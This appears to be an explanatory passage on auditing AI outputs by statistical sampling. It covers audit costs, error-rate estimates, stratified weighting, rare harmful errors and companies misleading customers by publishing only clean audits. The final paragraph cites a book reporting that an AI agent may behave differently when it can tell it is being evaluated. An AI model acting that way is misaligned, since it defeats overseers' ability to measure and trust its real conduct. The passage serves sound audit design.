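Checking 300 outputs at ten minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 at $60 an hour. Checking all 40,000 outputs in the first example would cost $400,000. The firm that writes price quotes should check them only if more than 4% are wrong. If an auditor found no errors in a sample of 300 quotes, that would be enough to decide against checking them, even if the auditor noticed only half of the errors.

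Most samples will contain some errors. If the auditor finds three in 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

An auditor can sample difficult outputs at a higher rate than routine ones. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 outputs are difficult and 800 are routine. An auditor who checks 100 of each might find 20 errors among the difficult ones and one among the routine ones. That is an error rate of 10.5%, which is too high for the full set because difficult outputs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the total. Weighting each group by its share of the total gives 4.8%, close to the true rate of 5%.

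An audit gives little evidence about errors that are rare and very harmful. If one output in 10,000 causes a disaster, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, though 40,000 outputs would contain about four. An auditor can also miss some kinds of error every time. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, two-thirds of the reviewers never found the unchecked number, even after a warning. Any number of clean audits by people like them would provide almost no evidence that such flaws are absent.

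The arithmetic also depends on honest sampling and reporting. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an audit of 300 will find no errors about 5% of the time. A company that ran ten such audits would have about a 40% chance of at least one clean result, and could mislead its customers by publishing only a clean one. Outputs that share a cause also provide less evidence. If one misunderstood instruction shaped 50 of the 300, those 50 are closer to one observation than to 50.

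Finally, the result applies only to outputs like those in the sample. A model update, a new group of users or a new kind of task can suddenly change the error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that an AI agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being evaluated, so auditors should sample ordinary work after the agent has finished it. A company that uses one assistant for 12 kinds of work, and wants a 1% limit on the error rate for each, needs 12 samples of 300, or 600 hours of checking. It would have to repeat much of that checking when it changed models.
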